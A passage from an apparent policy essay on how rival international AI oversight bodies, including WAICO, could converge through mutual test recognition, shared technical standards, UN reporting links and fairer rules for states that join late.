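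The comparison suggests that rival groups can converge, but slowly. The first two founders to move took 13 years, and the last two took 35. The two groups were also on friendly terms, since most of their members were military allies and the rest were neutral. The Soviet Union and its allies had their own rival economic organisation, Comecon. Comecon and the Community did not formally recognise each other until 1988, and convergence came only after Comecon collapsed in 1991. The United States and China trade far more than the two halves of Cold War Europe did, but their military rivalry makes them more like those two halves than like Britain and France.

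### Recognising each other's tests

If two bodies can't merge, they can at least try to make their rules compatible. Under mutual recognition, each accepts the other's results, so a developer doesn't have to pass two versions of the same test.

Forum shopping can also arise when rival bodies recognise each other's tests. Suppose one body's tests catch 90% of dangerous models and the other's catch 60%. If passing either set lets a developer sell in both markets, a developer with something to hide will choose the weaker tests, which miss 40% of dangerous models. If a model has to pass both sets, and each set misses models independently of the other, only 4% of dangerous models will get through. The bodies could reduce the risk by recognising one test at a time, after examiners on each side have repeated it and reached the same result.

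Even friendly governments are slow to gain confidence in each other's inspectors. The European Union and the United States agreed in 1998 to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but did not fully do so for human medicines until 2019, after each had assessed the other's inspectors. Chinese and American AI examiners would start with much less trust in each other.

Shared technical standards require less trust, because each body still makes its own decision. A standard might specify how to set up a test for hacking ability and score the answers, while each body decides what score is too high. The International Organization for Standardization already has a joint committee on AI in which both American and Chinese experts take part. If governments agreed on the method, they would at least know whether they disagreed about the facts or about how much risk to accept.

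Common wording can hide disagreement, though. Guey and colleagues cited a 2019 study by Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. Many endorsed the same few principles but differed widely over what they meant. A shared standard should therefore specify a test that examiners can repeat, such as whether an operator can shut down a model within ten seconds, instead of asking for "human control". WAICO may find this hard because, as Sytnik noted in Kommersant, its agreement doesn't provide for a permanent, independent group of technical experts.

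### A link through the United Nations

The UN is the obvious place to connect rival bodies, because nearly every state already belongs to it and both groups say they want to work with it. WAICO's agreement commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Under the September call, UN member states would build on existing international mechanisms. Guterres attended WAICO's signing ceremony and welcomed the call, the Hindustan Times reported.

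A useful link between the oversight bodies and the UN would give both sides specific duties. Each body could report once a year to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, using the same headings for accidents, tests and inspections. The UN's scientific panel could compare their methods and say where they conflict. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar relationship with the UN. It is independent, but it reports to the General Assembly every year and can refer a state that breaks its inspection agreement to the Security Council.

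The Security Council would be a weak part of any UN link between rival AI oversight bodies, because the United States and China could each veto action against themselves. Sytnik pointed out that the UN can offer 193 states a place to agree on principles, but has no chips, cloud computing or models to distribute. A UN link would make it harder for the two bodies to diverge unnoticed, but it would not give either a reason to admit the other's inspectors.

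### Rules that other states wrote

Many governments object to starting small because it asks them to obey rules they did not write. Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, told the Shanghai conference in July that "No country should remain only a consumer of artificial intelligence", RUSI reported. A state that joins ten years late may find that the founders have already chosen the tests, hired the staff and decided which risks count. Those choices will reflect the founders' worries. Even if all its tests are sound, a body makes a political decision when it spends its whole budget on escaped models and nothing on teaching poor countries to test the models they buy.

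Founders can reply that joining is voluntary, so latecomers consent to the rules. This is a fair answer while the body offers only advice and training. It becomes much less convincing if members refuse to sell chips to outsiders or ban outsiders' products, because a small country might then have no realistic alternative to joining. As this pressure becomes more effective, a government's signature becomes weaker evidence that it agrees with the rules.

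Strict limits on frontier training would mostly bind companies in the United States and China, so Kenya would give up very little and would be safer. But the same limits could deprive Uzbekistan of the cheap downloadable models it wants, and a rule that froze computing power at today's levels would preserve the lead of the countries that already have most of it.

WAICO also faces this objection, even though each member has one vote. Its Council and secretariat must represent different regions but do not have to rotate posts among them. Sytnik noted that the agreement sets no limit on how much of the budget a single donor can provide and requires no public register of contributions.

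A founding coalition can't give a vote to every state that might join later, but it can leave some decisions open. It could invite outsiders to comment on drafts, then publish an answer to each objection. It could also require a full review of the rules after five years, or sooner if membership doubles, and let newcomers vote in that review on the same terms as founders. A simple majority could decide on training, staffing and which languages to test, even if loosening the strict limits took a much larger one. Newcomers could then influence what the body does for them without being able to remove the protection it gives everyone else.
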